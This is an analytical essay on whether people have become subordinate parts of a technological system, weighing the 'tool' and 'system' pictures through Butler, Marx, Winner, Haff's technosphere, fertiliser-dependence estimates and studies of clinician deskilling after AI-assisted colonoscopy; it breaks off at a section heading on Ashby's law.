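# Whether humans could become dependent parts of a technological system

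## Two ways to describe people and their machines

Most discussion of technology assumes that people are in charge of it. A tool is something a person uses for a purpose, and on this assumption a railway or a computer network is just a larger tool. Since the middle of the nineteenth century, a handful of writers have instead described people as components of a technological system, meaning a lasting network of machines, infrastructure and organisations, together with the people who keep it running. In this description, it is the system that grows, competes and sets the terms for the people in it. Even if those people are indispensable and comfortable, their needs may not come first.

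In the usual description, which we will call the tool picture, humans are the unit that acts and dominates, and technology is what they use. In the rival description, the system picture, that unit is the technological system, and humans are among its parts.

An electricity grid is a good case for trying both descriptions. At every moment, power stations have to supply almost exactly as much power as customers use, because the wires store hardly any energy. The frequency of the current shows how well supply and demand match. It should be 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. It falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when there is too much supply. Automatic controls correct small errors. People in a control room watch for larger ones and step in, for example by telling a gas plant to raise its output or, as a last resort, by cutting off some districts to keep the others supplied.

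One description treats the electricity grid as a tool. People wanted light, refrigeration and working hospitals, so engineers designed a network to supply them, and governments and companies paid for it. Operators control the grid on everyone's behalf, using the frequency display as a driver uses a speedometer. If the public wanted a different grid, it could vote and pay for one.

The system version uses the same facts. The grid runs only while the frequency stays inside a narrow band, so someone has to be in the control room at all hours, including holidays. The company recruits and trains operators and gives them procedures that match actions to readings. When the frequency drops, operators follow the procedures, and those who don't soon lose the job. When one retires, another takes over and the network runs as before. Several million customers have arranged their homes and work around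 a constant supply, so stopping it would cause an emergency. Described this way, the operator looks like a *part*, meaning a component that a larger whole sustains and whose behaviour is largely determined by the needs of that whole.

Both versions are factually accurate. They differ over what would happen if the people's interests ever conflicted with keeping the network running, and on an ordinary night there is no such conflict.

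### Depending, giving way, dominating

"We cannot do without technology" and "technology rules us" are separate claims. Writers on this subject easily move from the first to the second, so it helps to have a different word for each.

A *depends* on B if A would fail or shrink greatly without B. Dependence can be mutual, as it is between a power grid and the town that staffs it. A is *subordinate* to B if A regularly gives way when their requirements conflict. A network's requirements are the conditions without which it stops working, so it can have requirements without wanting anything. *Dominance* is the power to set the conditions under which others live.

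A dairy farm shows the difference between dependence, subordination and dominance. The farmer would be ruined without the herd, and most of the herd would die without the farmer, so they depend on each other. But when the cow's needs conflict with the farm's, for instance over who gets the milk, the cow always gives way, which is subordination. The farmer also decides where the cow lives, what it eats and when it dies, which is dominance. Subordination can occur without dominance. For example, a shop may always give way to its only supplier over delivery dates, while the supplier has no say in anything else the shopkeeper does. Dominance also has little to do with numbers or total weight. Chickens outnumber people several times over, and plants outweigh all the animals on Earth, but we don't regard either as dominant.

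### The argument in steps

With those words in place, the case for the system picture goes roughly like this:

1. People cannot live at anything near their present numbers without the technological system.
2. The system's requirements constrain what people do.
3. Competition favours the systems whose requirements people meet over the systems whose requirements they neglect.
4. So the technological system, rather than humanity, is the unit that dominates.

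The claim about numbers is that people depend on machines. Testing it would mean estimating how many people could still eat and drink if the pumps, fertiliser plants and lorries stopped, and how quickly anyone could improvise a substitute. The test should also cover the machines' dependence on people, by estimating how long they would last with nobody to repair them.

The claim about constraint needs more care, because something can constrain people without making them subordinate to it. Gravity and the rules of chess both constrain what people do, but it would be odd to call anybody subordinate to either. A night shift in the control room is weak evidence of subordination as long as the operator, the company and the town all want the lights on. Better evidence would be a series of cases in which people wanted one thing, the network required another, and the people gave way although they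 were formally free to do otherwise.

Testing the claim about competition requires larger-scale historical evidence on how groups that rejected a technology fared compared with similar groups that adopted it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed the claim in a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. An old reply to people who think technology drives history is that technology only opens a door. Dafoe answers that military and economic competition then pushes everyone through it. Drawing on the historian Thomas Hughes, he gives the example of Britain, which kept small local power systems that arguably suited its preference for local government, until the extra cost became excessive and the country moved to a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, which looks too late because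 Parliament legislated for the national grid in 1926. War can therefore hardly have forced the decision in the way he suggests, though cost may well have.

Even if all of this were true, the conclusion would not follow, because dependence, constraint and competition are all compatible with some people using machines to dominate the rest. On the tool picture, a country that beats its neighbours because it has the better grid is a group of people using a tool against other people. The conclusion follows only if nobody stands outside the system, so that owners, ministers and generals also give way when its requirements conflict with theirs, and no group of people, however well placed, sets the conditions. Most of the disagreement is about this unlisted step.

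### What the tool picture has going for it

People design machines, own them, pay for them and switch them off. Machines, at least ones like transformers and turbines, have no purposes of their own. Every purpose in a power grid's control room belongs to people: the operator, the shareholders, the regulator and the customers. When a manager says the grid required a decision, it is usually possible to find out who made it and who gained from it.

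In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) spells out the sequence that the tool picture assumes. Someone starts with an end in mind, chooses an instrument after weighing the alternatives, uses it properly, and judges the result against the original end. Winner thinks this sequence is the exception in practice. In large systems, hardly anyone has access to all of it. A person who switches on a lamp enters at the last step and had no part in setting the aims or making the design. Winner prefers to call this "utilization" rather than use. A defender of the tool picture can accept all this and reply that people still carry out every step, even if different people carry out different steps.

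A later generation of historians and sociologists argued forcefully for that reply. Dafoe, who encountered their work as a doctoral student, recalls that the social constructivists studied how particular technologies came about and found rivalries, ideologies, dead ends and competing visions of what a bicycle should look like. At that level of detail, they saw people making decisions rather than "technology" acting on its own. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that some of this came from moral irritation, since "we had no choice" is a convenient excuse for decision-makers, and Dafoe agreed that critics often make that argument. The tool picture does keep people answerable for their decisions, which is a good reason to hope it is true but isn't evidence for or against it.

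In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) makes a more logical complaint, that his colleagues confuse a workable perspective with the superior one. One can think of people as the sexual organs of machines, as the media theorist Marshall McLuhan did. Lanier, crediting the anthropologist Steve Barnett, notes that one can equally well think of a person as excrement's way of making more excrement. "X's way of making more X" fits anything that keeps recurring with human help, so the fit alone is no reason to prefer the system picture. To be useful, the system picture has to lead someone to expect an event that the tool picture would not.

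The objection that machines have no purposes is less damaging to the system picture than it appears, because the picture depends only on requirements and selection. Wheat has no purposes either, and it has spread across several continents because people who grew it did well. The off switch is a harder problem. People can turn off any single machine, but whoever turns off their own part of the network bears the losses alone while the rest keeps running. It is therefore not obvious that being able to stop each part means being able to stop the whole.

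Dafoe also points out that scholars' conclusions tend to depend on their method. Those who study events up close find individuals making choices, while those who study centuries find trends that no individual seems to affect. He compares the second group to someone who notices that the sea rises and falls with the moon, long before anyone can explain how the moon causes it. Experts on wind and on thrown stones would be wrong to dismiss that observation. This is fair, but the comparison assumes that long trends need a cause beyond people's choices. Transport has become faster over the centuries, and a perfectly good explanation is that people in most centuries have wanted to travel faster.

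### Butler, who argued both sides

The idea that machines might come to dominate people can be traced fairly exactly in print to June 1863, when the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, ran *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist. In a serious tone, he applied Darwin's *Origin of Species*, then four years old, to steam engines and watches. He argued that machines descend from earlier machines, that usefulness to people does for them what natural selection does for animals, and that they improve far faster than animals do. Eventually, he wrote, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

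Butler's satirical letter of 1863 already describes people who are needed and looked after but no longer supreme. Butler insists that machines need people to build, feed and repair them, and that if humanity vanished the machines would be as badly off as people would be without their animals, or worse. He also expects the domesticated humans to be treated well and probably to be happier than before. The machines would still hold the "real supremacy".

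His argument that this servitude had already begun is weaker. He calls for the destruction of every machine, and says that if this is impossible, that proves our servitude has begun. But it would prove only that we depend on machines. People could not give up cooking or clothes either, and nobody calls that servitude. His other evidence, that more men every day spend their lives tending machines, supports his claim better, but he gives no figures and does not ask who benefits from the work.

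Two years later Butler contradicted himself in the same newspaper. "Lucubratio Ebria", which his editors reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, says it is a mistake to treat machines as creatures with their own course of development, and attributes the mistake to "a previous correspondent". Butler now describes machines as extra limbs. A man keeps his memory in a pocket-book (philosophers now discuss a similar claim as the extended mind), and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Humans have become "machinate" mammals, who compete as people with their equipment attached. Butler also draws a consequence unrelated to machines taking over, which anyone attracted to the limb theory ought to accept with it. The rich can attach far more limbs than the poor, so the widest gap between kinds of human being is now between rich and poor.

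Butler put both positions into *Erewhon* (1872), his novel about a country that has outlawed advanced machinery. Its chapters called "The Book of the Machines" present a treatise against machines, followed by an opponent's defence of them as limbs. The 1863 letter had mentioned in passing that machines are selected by their usefulness to people, and in the treatise Butler builds on this to argue that machines come to rule by serving. People look after, copy and improve the machines that serve them well and drop the rest, so the kinds that serve well multiply. This makes the question harder to settle, because the usefulness of machines is the most obvious evidence for the view that they are tools, but on Butler's mechanism it is also what the early stages of human subordination would look like.

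### Marx and the question of who is ruling

Butler wrote about machines as a rival species. In February 1858, five years before Butler's letter, Karl Marx had described the worker as a component and named a different ruler, in notebooks that remained unpublished until the twentieth century. The passage's usual title is not Marx's own. *Marx against Marx*, a critical reading of the text, observes that the title is misleading, since Marx's subject is the replacement of separate machines by a single automatic system.

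Marx's *The Fragment on Machines* contrasts the automatic factory with the hand tool. A worker uses a tool with skill and strength, and the result depends on how good the worker is. In the automatic factory, the skill has moved into the machinery. The worker passes the machinery's action on to the raw material, supervises it and guards against interruptions. The movement of the machinery regulates the worker's activity, "and not the opposite", and workers become the system's "conscious linkages". A little later in the same notebooks, published in English as the *Grundrisse* (1973), the human being becomes a "watchman and regulator" of production, a description that fits a grid operator well.

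The *Fragment* describes direct labour as "indispensable but subordinate" to science applied to production and to the combined effort of society. Both of those consist largely of other people's work, so the phrase supports the system picture less than it seems to out of context. Marx says that machinery confronts the worker as a ruling power, but only as a form of capital and only because the worker meets it as a wage-worker. Machinery would be just as useful if it stopped being capital, and he denies that capitalist ownership is the best arrangement for using it.

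Marx accepts that people can be parts but rejects the conclusion that the machinery dominates them. He finds a social relation behind the machinery, which people could change. One way to test this would be to change who owns the machinery and see whether workers still have to adapt to it. States own some power grids and shareholders own others, and the night shift looks much the same in both. Marx could answer that a state utility still pays wages, so the social relation remains. That answer is reasonable, but it leaves very few places to run the test.

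### Ellul and Winner: changing what people want

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul shifted the question from factory work to how people think. He wrote about *la technique*, which includes organisations and methods as well as machines. As Winner presents him, Ellul held that technique depends on people's wants and choices at every step and advances only by meeting social needs. His complaint is that people have stopped examining their ends. They assume that they know what happiness or justice is, and ask instead which method is most effective. They still talk about these ends, but what gets done depends on the methods available.

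Winner turns this into a more usable idea called reverse adaptation, which he defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". On the tool picture, by contrast, people choose means to suit their ends. In reverse adaptation, people take standards such as efficiency and speed, which make sense for a generating station, and apply them to leisure, learning and conversation, where they would once have seemed out of place. Winner's example is the popularity of speed-reading courses, which treat a book as information to absorb as fast as possible.

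He describes two ways this could happen. One is psychological. People who spend their working days under technical standards come to apply those standards to the rest of their lives. He draws on Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young people and thought that modern society demands so much problem-solving and self-control that play, fantasy and feeling come second. The other is institutional. Meetings, budgets and forms can present every choice so that only arguments about effectiveness count, whatever the people involved may privately care about.

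Winner limits his claim. He says the car does not drive itself; someone is at the wheel, but the relation between driver and car is no longer the one people expect. Reverse adaptation is hard to demonstrate. Some people took speed-reading courses, but this fashion might have come from technical systems, from competition for office jobs, or from a liking for self-improvement that is older than either. To show reverse adaptation, one would need to know what people wanted before the system arrived, and to rule out that they changed their minds for good reasons, such as discovering that they liked the new thing better.

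If it does happen, it partly supplies the step missing from the numbered argument. Owners and ministers are as susceptible to it as anyone. A utility's chief executive who can no longer think of a reason to run the company except to run it more efficiently is not using the system from outside. Winner writes of a technical system's "human parts", and the geoscientist Peter Haff later extended the idea to the whole planet with his term "technosphere".

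### Why it could be a catastrophe with no deaths

Butler's domesticated humans are alive, healthy and content, but their situation can still be classed with nuclear war as an existential risk. The usual reason is the definition in *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which covers any risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or could "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second of these can happen without a single death.

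Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He calls the worst harms terminal. They either kill their victims or irreversibly destroy most of their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to, as a life sentence would for one person or permanent enslavement would for a group. An existential risk is a terminal risk to all of humankind. One kind is the "crunch", in which human life goes on but can never develop into the technologically enhanced society that he calls posthumanity. Another is the "whimper", in which such a society does arise but gradually and permanently loses almost everything we value. Lasting subordination to a technological system could be either a crunch or a whimper, depending on how much enhancement comes with it.

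Under this definition, the loss of potential must be both drastic and permanent. Bostrom counts even a worldwide dark age as endurable if it ends, so a century of relying on electricity falls far short, as does a tedious job in a control room. Dependence also doesn't curtail anyone's potential by itself, since an electrical grid lets people do a great deal that they otherwise couldn't. Anyone who calls the system picture a catastrophe must show that a much better future was open to humanity, that subordination closed it off, and that there is no way back.

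Reverse adaptation makes this harder to judge than Bostrom's other cases. He measures terminal harm against the life the victims aspire to. Prisoners know what they are missing, but people who had fully adjusted their aspirations to what the system provides would be living the life they aspired to, so by that measure they would have lost nothing. The definition of existential risk avoids this problem because it is based on potential rather than aspiration, but whoever applies it has to judge what people could have become, and can't rely on the preferences those people ended up with.

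## How much people and machines depend on each other

The case for seeing people as parts of a technological system starts from the claim that far fewer people could live without machines than are alive today. Published estimates support this claim, but the lowest figure is ten million people while others imply a few billion, mainly because each estimate assumes the loss of something different.

### How many people could live without industry

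Peter Haff gives the lowest figure, arguing that without the technosphere humanity would shrink towards its Stone Age size of no more than ten million, or about one in eight hundred of the people now alive. That is a plausible number of hunter-gatherers, but it depends on the survivors having only Stone Age means. Even without power stations and container ports, they would still know how to farm. About a billion people were alive in 1800, when almost all farmers worked with hand tools and animals, so the growth from ten million to a billion had little to do with industry.

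Fertiliser shows more clearly what industry adds. Crops need nitrogen, which makes up 78 per cent of the air, but most plants cannot use it in that form. In 1908 the chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent for combining it with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure to make ammonia. Carl Bosch scaled up the process, and about four-fifths of the nitrogen it captures now goes into fertiliser. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, 2008) estimated that nitrogen from this process fed 44 per cent of the world's population in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil had earlier estimated about 40 per cent for the end of the twentieth century.

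These percentages depend on a guess about how farming would have developed without the extra nitrogen. Erisman assumes that other improvements, such as better seed and machinery, would have raised productivity by 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000. By Erisman's figures, a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008. In a rough calculation, the other improvements alone would have raised the 1908 figure by 20 per cent, to about 2.3 people, leaving 2.0 who depend on fertiliser for their food. That is 47 per cent of the total, close to the published figure. If the other improvements had raised productivity by 50 per cent, the same calculation would give 34 per cent.

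The estimate also assumes present diets and farming practices. In 2005 farmers used about 100 million tonnes of manufactured nitrogen, and people consumed 17 million tonnes in their food. Much of the rest leaked into air and water, and meat production wasted a good deal of it. A population that ate less meat and spread fertiliser more carefully could manage with fewer ammonia plants, given time. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* gives a later figure of 3.5 billion people in 2015, but it applies Erisman's share of 48 per cent to a larger population, assuming that the share had not changed.

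In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) modelled a sudden worldwide loss of electricity, such as an extreme solar storm might cause. They divided the world's farmland into small map squares and measured how yields of wheat, rice, maize and soybeans vary today with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. They then used that relationship to predict what the same land would yield without the industrial inputs.

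In the first year, farmers in the model still have diesel for their tractors, because existing stocks would last about a year. They have only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide, and no electric irrigation pumps. Yields fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. After that, cattle replace the tractors, their manure is the only added nitrogen, and yields settle 35 to 48 per cent below today's. Losses reach 75 per cent in heavily industrialised regions such as Central Europe, but are about 25 per cent in Africa.

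Moersdorf and colleagues expect real losses to be larger, partly because they had no worldwide data on seeds or on what farmers know. Their model in effect treats a farmer who has just lost a tractor like one who has always farmed without one and so has suitable seed, trained animals and a lifetime of practice. An earlier estimate, based on preindustrial yields, was a loss of 60 per cent.

Even so, half a harvest is a lot of food, particularly if people eat the maize and soybeans that now go to animals. But it might not reach them. The model assumes that some transport keeps running, and the world's food reserves last only four to seven months. Without lorries, a city could starve even with a decent harvest nearby. The death toll might therefore be far higher than the yields alone would indicate if industry stopped suddenly, and far lower if it declined gradually. Dependence only requires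 that humanity would shrink greatly, and a sudden stop would probably cause that under any of the estimates.

### Forgetting how to manage without

People can also become more dependent by losing a skill they once had. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for this because hospitals track the results. The doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of performance. Software can now analyze the same video and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

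Four Polish centres installed such software at the end of 2021 and afterwards switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. It left out each centre's first hundred examinations so that the doctors had time to get used to the software. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though the true effect could be quite small. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

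The study had no comparison group of doctors who never had the software, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible for the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take people off their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, with and without the software, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors may have been less thorough because they were busier. Budzyń and colleagues still found the decline after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. They also note that rates fell most at the two centres where they had initially been highest, which would happen anyway if those initial rates were partly luck.

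With the software switched on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent. This was lower than the same doctors' unaided rate a few months earlier, although after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have lost some skill that the software only partly made up for, or the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas.

By contrast, a longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline in unaided detection. It followed a single Japanese centre for three years. The centre put the software in half of its examination rooms, and the study compared 4,712 matched patients, half from each kind of room. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas even got better at finding them without the software. An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but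 warns that it comes from one centre and that the research team included developers of the software.

The measure itself may be flawed. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (February 2026), a letter, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors working without the software found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with tiny growths of little importance. If that is right, a doctor's detection rate could rise or fall without much change in the skill that saves lives. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

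Later reviews have found little more evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, mentions a prospective trial that found neither improvement nor decline.

Experiments outside medicine avoid the problem of changing patients. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people had an AI's help with reading-comprehension problems and then lost it, while 83 others had none. On the last three problems, which everyone did alone, the first group solved 76 per cent and the second 89 per cent, and the first group also skipped more problems. People don't forget how to read during an experiment, so the first group probably tried less hard. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that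 the Polish doctors also became less motivated and less focused on days without the software. People can start trying harder again as soon as they notice that they need to. It would be much harder to recover a skill that a whole generation of doctors had never learned, and none of these studies lasted long enough to show whether that will happen.

Patients may still be better off with the software. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes records from several US health systems in which recorded adenoma detection rose from 1.8 per cent of patients before the AI era to 3.6 per cent during it. These rates are so far below the Polish ones that the two studies must count differently. Comparing the two eras also can't show how much of the rise is due to software. But any loss of unaided skill harms patients only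 when the software is unavailable.

### What machines need from people

Butler accepted in 1863 that machines need people to build, feed and repair them. *Three revolutions*, an essay on a Duke University site that describes the technosphere as a geological phenomenon, also states that without people "there would be no technosphere."

An electricity grid would be among the first things to fail if everyone stayed at home. Automatic controls would keep the power flowing for a while. Then a storm would bring down a line or a power station would shut itself off, and nobody would be there to reroute the power or restart the plant. Spare parts would run out too. Large transformers are often custom-made and, according to Moersdorf and colleagues, take 12 to 24 months to produce. They list four ways the world could lose its electricity, including an epidemic so frightening that people in critical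 industries stop going to work, although it would have to be considerably deadlier than COVID-19. In the spring of 2020, New York's grid operator had some of its control-room staff live on site for weeks to keep the infection out.

A shutdown of mines and chip factories would take longer to have an effect, but it would be harder to reverse. Many mines flood when the pumps stop, and without new copper and iron there are no new transformers. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, on machines that engineers must constantly clean, adjust and repair. If the factories stopped, the chips already in use would keep working, probably for years. As those chips failed, so would the control equipment in power stations and in the mines and factories needed to make replacements.

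Strikes are the nearest thing to a test of how much machines depend on people, since no whole industry's staff has ever left for good. In May 1974, loyalist strikers in Northern Ireland, including power-station workers, drastically cut the region's electricity supply, and its government collapsed after two weeks. Strikes probably understate the dependence, because most strikers want a workplace to go back to. Striking miners, for example, usually leave someone to look after the pumps so the mine doesn't flood.

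In the literal sense, machines depend on people more than people depend on machines. If every machine vanished, at least millions of people would survive, but if every person vanished, nothing would repair or replace the machines. Only AI and robots that could do all the upkeep would change that. This counts against the idea that people could become dependent parts of a technological system, but less than it might seem to. Such a system includes its people by definition, much as a body includes its cells, and a body's need for cells doesn't put any particular cell in charge.

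### Fire and wheat

People have needed fire since before they kept records. Cooking makes food safer and easier to digest, every known society cooks, and a population that lost fire altogether would shrink greatly. A fire also goes out unless someone feeds it, which in a cold country can mean hours of cutting and carrying wood. Hardly anyone claims that fire dominates us, even though we depend on it and work to keep it burning.

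The claim sounds odd because needing fire doesn't mean that we give way to it in a conflict. A newborn depends on its parents for everything, yet they give way to it when it cries at night.

Wheat is a more difficult case, because farmers do organise their year around it and work very long days at harvest. Domesticated wheat also depends on farmers, because its ripe grains stay on the stalk, which makes them easier to harvest but leaves the plant barely able to spread its own seed. But farmers can sow barley the next year, and people who usually eat bread can eat rice, whereas wheat has no other species to sow it.

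*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers how a country might feed itself if it could grow no crops and harvest no wild plants or fish. The scenario is deliberately extreme and assumes that the disaster leaves people and factories unharmed. In the United States, large food reserves would allow time to scale up alternative foods, and varied industry would let the country manage without much trade. On those assumptions, replacing farms would make people depend even more on factories.

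### What it would cost to leave

The fire and wheat comparisons bring in the possibility of leaving, as well as dependence. Two sides can need each other badly and still differ in who can leave, how quickly, and how much they would lose. A side's loss is what it has now minus what it would have after leaving. In a dispute, the side that would lose more has more reason to accept bad terms. People can face this pressure from a network without any threat being made, because the network stops working when they don't meet its requirements, and they bear the loss.

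Here is an example with invented figures. An electricity network supplies two million households, 20,000 of them in one town. Every household pays €1,000 a year. €700 covers fuel and other costs that the network would save if the household left, and €300 goes towards wires and staff that the network would need anyway. The town could build its own supply from solar panels, batteries and a generator, but that would take three years to set up and then cost €2,500 per household a year.

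| Who leaves | Yearly cost to those who leave | Yearly cost to the network |
|---|---|---|
| The town (20,000 households) | €30 million | €6 million |
| All customers (2 million households) | €3 billion | €600 million, and it closes |

Now suppose the network is short of power on winter evenings, and its managers decide to cut off this town first. That costs the town €10 million a year and saves the network €4 million. The town objects, but leaving would cost it €30 million, so it puts up with the cuts. The town has much less to bargain with, because the network would be better off without it if its demands cost the network more than €6 million a year.

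A sudden cutoff would make the difference larger. If the supply stopped tonight, spoiled food and lost work might cost each household €50 a day, or €7 million for the whole town in the first week, while the network would lose about €115,000. If disputes kept going this way, the town would be subordinate to the network in the sense used here, both because it depends on the network and because the network hardly depends on it.

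If every town left together, each household would still lose €1,500 a year, and probably more because everyone would be buying batteries at once, but the network would have no customers and would close. The towns would therefore be in a strong position if they acted together, even with the same wires and prices, but acting together is difficult, so each town remains weak. The cost of leaving also changes over time. If the last engineers who know how to run a small independent supply retire, leaving will cost more than the estimated €2,500 per household, so the loss of skills would matter even in a town that never had a power cut.

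Two British coal strikes show how much it can matter how long each side can manage without the other. In January 1972 the miners stopped work. In February, with power stations short of coal, the government declared a state of emergency and power cuts began. Less than two weeks later the government agreed to a large pay rise. When the miners struck again in 1984, the power stations had built up big stocks of coal and could burn more oil. The strike lasted almost a year without power cuts, and the miners went back without an agreement. In both strikes the country needed electricity and the miners needed their wages, but in the second the government could hold out for longer.

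The winner in 1985, however, was a government, so the strike is evidence that some people prevailed over others. For people to be dependent parts of a system, ministers and managers must also be unable to leave it without serious harm. That is probably true of the technological system as a whole. The food estimates suggest that if industry stopped suddenly, a very large share of humanity would be at risk, and no minister could exempt a whole country from that. In that respect we are a little like mitochondria, the former bacteria inside our cells that can no longer live anywhere else. But hardly any real dispute is about leaving the whole system. People argue over smaller things, such as a new power line or the pay for a night shift, and they can often find another supplier, appeal to a regulator or vote for someone else.

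## Haff's argument that people are parts of the technosphere

A household that changes its electricity supplier or complains to a regulator is still inside the technological system, because suppliers and regulators are parts of it too. Peter Haff, a physicist by training who taught geology and civil engineering at Duke University until he retired, built a theory on this observation. He treated all the world's technology, along with the people and institutions that run it, as one physical system, the *technosphere*. In his account, people are essential to the technosphere but subordinate to it, and nobody controls it.

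### Technology seen from outside

Haff's technosphere includes power grids, banks, cities, farms and governments, along with all their parts, such as tractors, office memos and humans. He also counts religious institutions and charities. In *Technosphere*, a handbook entry, Haff (2023) adds artworks, farm soils and most of the people in the world.

Haff wanted to look at the technosphere from outside because he thought people inside it see mainly what is close to them and overrate its importance. In an interview, Hörl and Haff discuss this habit of putting humans at the centre, and Haff compares a person to a molecule in a wave. The molecule bumps into its neighbours, but the wave still carries it along. Meteorologists measure wind and pressure without following individual molecules, and Haff hoped to describe civilisation in the same way. He avoided the name "anthroposphere" because it would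 suggest that humans cause everything that happens there.

In *2.3 The Anthropocene Illusion*, Haff recommends starting from a picture that "strips away every trace of human essence". This limits the method, because if a description leaves out people's aims from the start, their absence from the conclusion can't count as a finding. Similarly, a physicist could describe a football match as twenty-two bodies moving around a ball without ever learning about the offside rule.

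Haff's 2013 paper on technology as a geological phenomenon compares the technosphere with the older spheres of air, water, rock and life. Like them, it extends around the world. Haff's example is the modern state, which he regards as a technology of political organisation and which almost nobody can now live outside. *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk* (Mendes, 2021) examines Haff's paper in detail.

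The technosphere also captures huge amounts of energy and material. In 2013 Haff put its energy use at about 17 terawatts of primary power, meaning the energy in fuels and other sources before it is converted into electricity or motion. The figure is now about 19 or 20 terawatts, depending on how one counts firewood, nuclear power and renewables. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all eight billion human bodies use only about 0.8 terawatts. Mendes cites an estimate that cities alone have a mass of 11 trillion tonnes, or 37 per cent of the technosphere, which implies a total of about 30 trillion tonnes, or more than 3,600 tonnes per person. This total includes ploughed soil and the made ground under cities. Buildings, roads and other manufactured objects alone come to something closer to one trillion tonnes. Large figures like these are not evidence of dominance, since plants capture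 over 100 terawatts of sunlight.

The technosphere also uses information from the other spheres. Haff regards domestic animals, for example, as new technological parts that follow an old design, the DNA that breeders took from the biosphere. He considers the technosphere autonomous, meaning largely beyond human control.

The technosphere falls short on one of Haff's own tests because it recycles little of its waste. The older spheres recycle most of theirs, as a forest does when fallen leaves turn into soil. Waste could accumulate until the technosphere stops working, so Haff never claimed that it was sure to last.

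### Six rules and one commuter

Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, condensed his theory into six rules about people and large technologies. As Mendes quotes him, he meant them as physical necessities, not as an analogy. To illustrate the rules, suppose a nurse takes the metro to her hospital every morning in a city where it carries a million passengers a day.

Under the rule of inaccessibility, large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of the people in them. Figures for a whole metro, such as total journeys or average delay, cover so many people that the nurse makes no visible difference to them. The metro can affect her only through things of about her own size, such as a ticket barrier, an inspector or a screen showing a cancelled train. This description was more accurate in 2014 than it is now, because a phone is also about her size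 but can carry instructions that software has worked out for her alone.

Under the rule of impotence, most people cannot significantly affect a large technological system. If the nurse stays at home, the metro still carries the other 999,999 passengers. If she writes to ask for a later last train, the timetable will probably stay the same. A network that changed course whenever one passenger did would soon stop working, so most existing networks can absorb what individuals do. Haff allows exceptions, such as a saboteur who blacks out part of a power grid.

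The rule of control is that a person cannot control a technological system that is capable of more kinds of behaviour than the person is. For example, the metro may have a jammed door, a signal fault and a dangerously full platform in three different places at once, and one dispatcher may be unable to attend to them all. Haff's claim that the technosphere is autonomous depends mostly on this rule, which is supported by a theorem.

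The rule of reciprocity limits direct, two-way interaction to systems of about a person's own size. The nurse can press a door button or argue with the inspector, but she cannot interact directly with a single transistor in her travel card or with the metro as a whole. The metro's director cannot interact directly with the whole metro either, and spends the day with deputies, reports and screens. Haff thinks that people who overlook this come to believe that humans created and control large-scale technology.

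Under the rule of performance, most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere going. The nurse's fare helps pay for the metro, and her shift helps patients get back to their jobs. Haff writes that from the technosphere's point of view the sick and the homeless are "broken parts", which it discards unless they can become serviceable again. This description implies that hospitals exist to make people fit for work, but real hospitals spend a large share of their money on people who have retired and will never work again. Haff could reply that workers are more productive if they know that someone will look after them in old age. That may be true, but one could use this kind of reply to classify any kindness as maintenance of the technosphere.

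Under the rule of provision, the technosphere must give most people surroundings in which they can survive and do their work. The metro therefore has lights and ventilation, and the city supplies the nurse with clean water and a wage. The rule guarantees only what the system needs to function, so it may not protect people whose work the system could get elsewhere. Haff thinks that performance and provision reinforce each other, because people want the goods and services on offer, they work to pay for them, and their work extends the system.

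None of this requires force, and on most mornings the nurse experiences only incentives. *Hierarchical Transitions + the Rules of the Technosphere*, an essay that compares Haff's ideas with evolutionary biology, lists incentives among his examples of constraints, along with statutes and physical barriers such as walls.

### What Ashby's law shows about control

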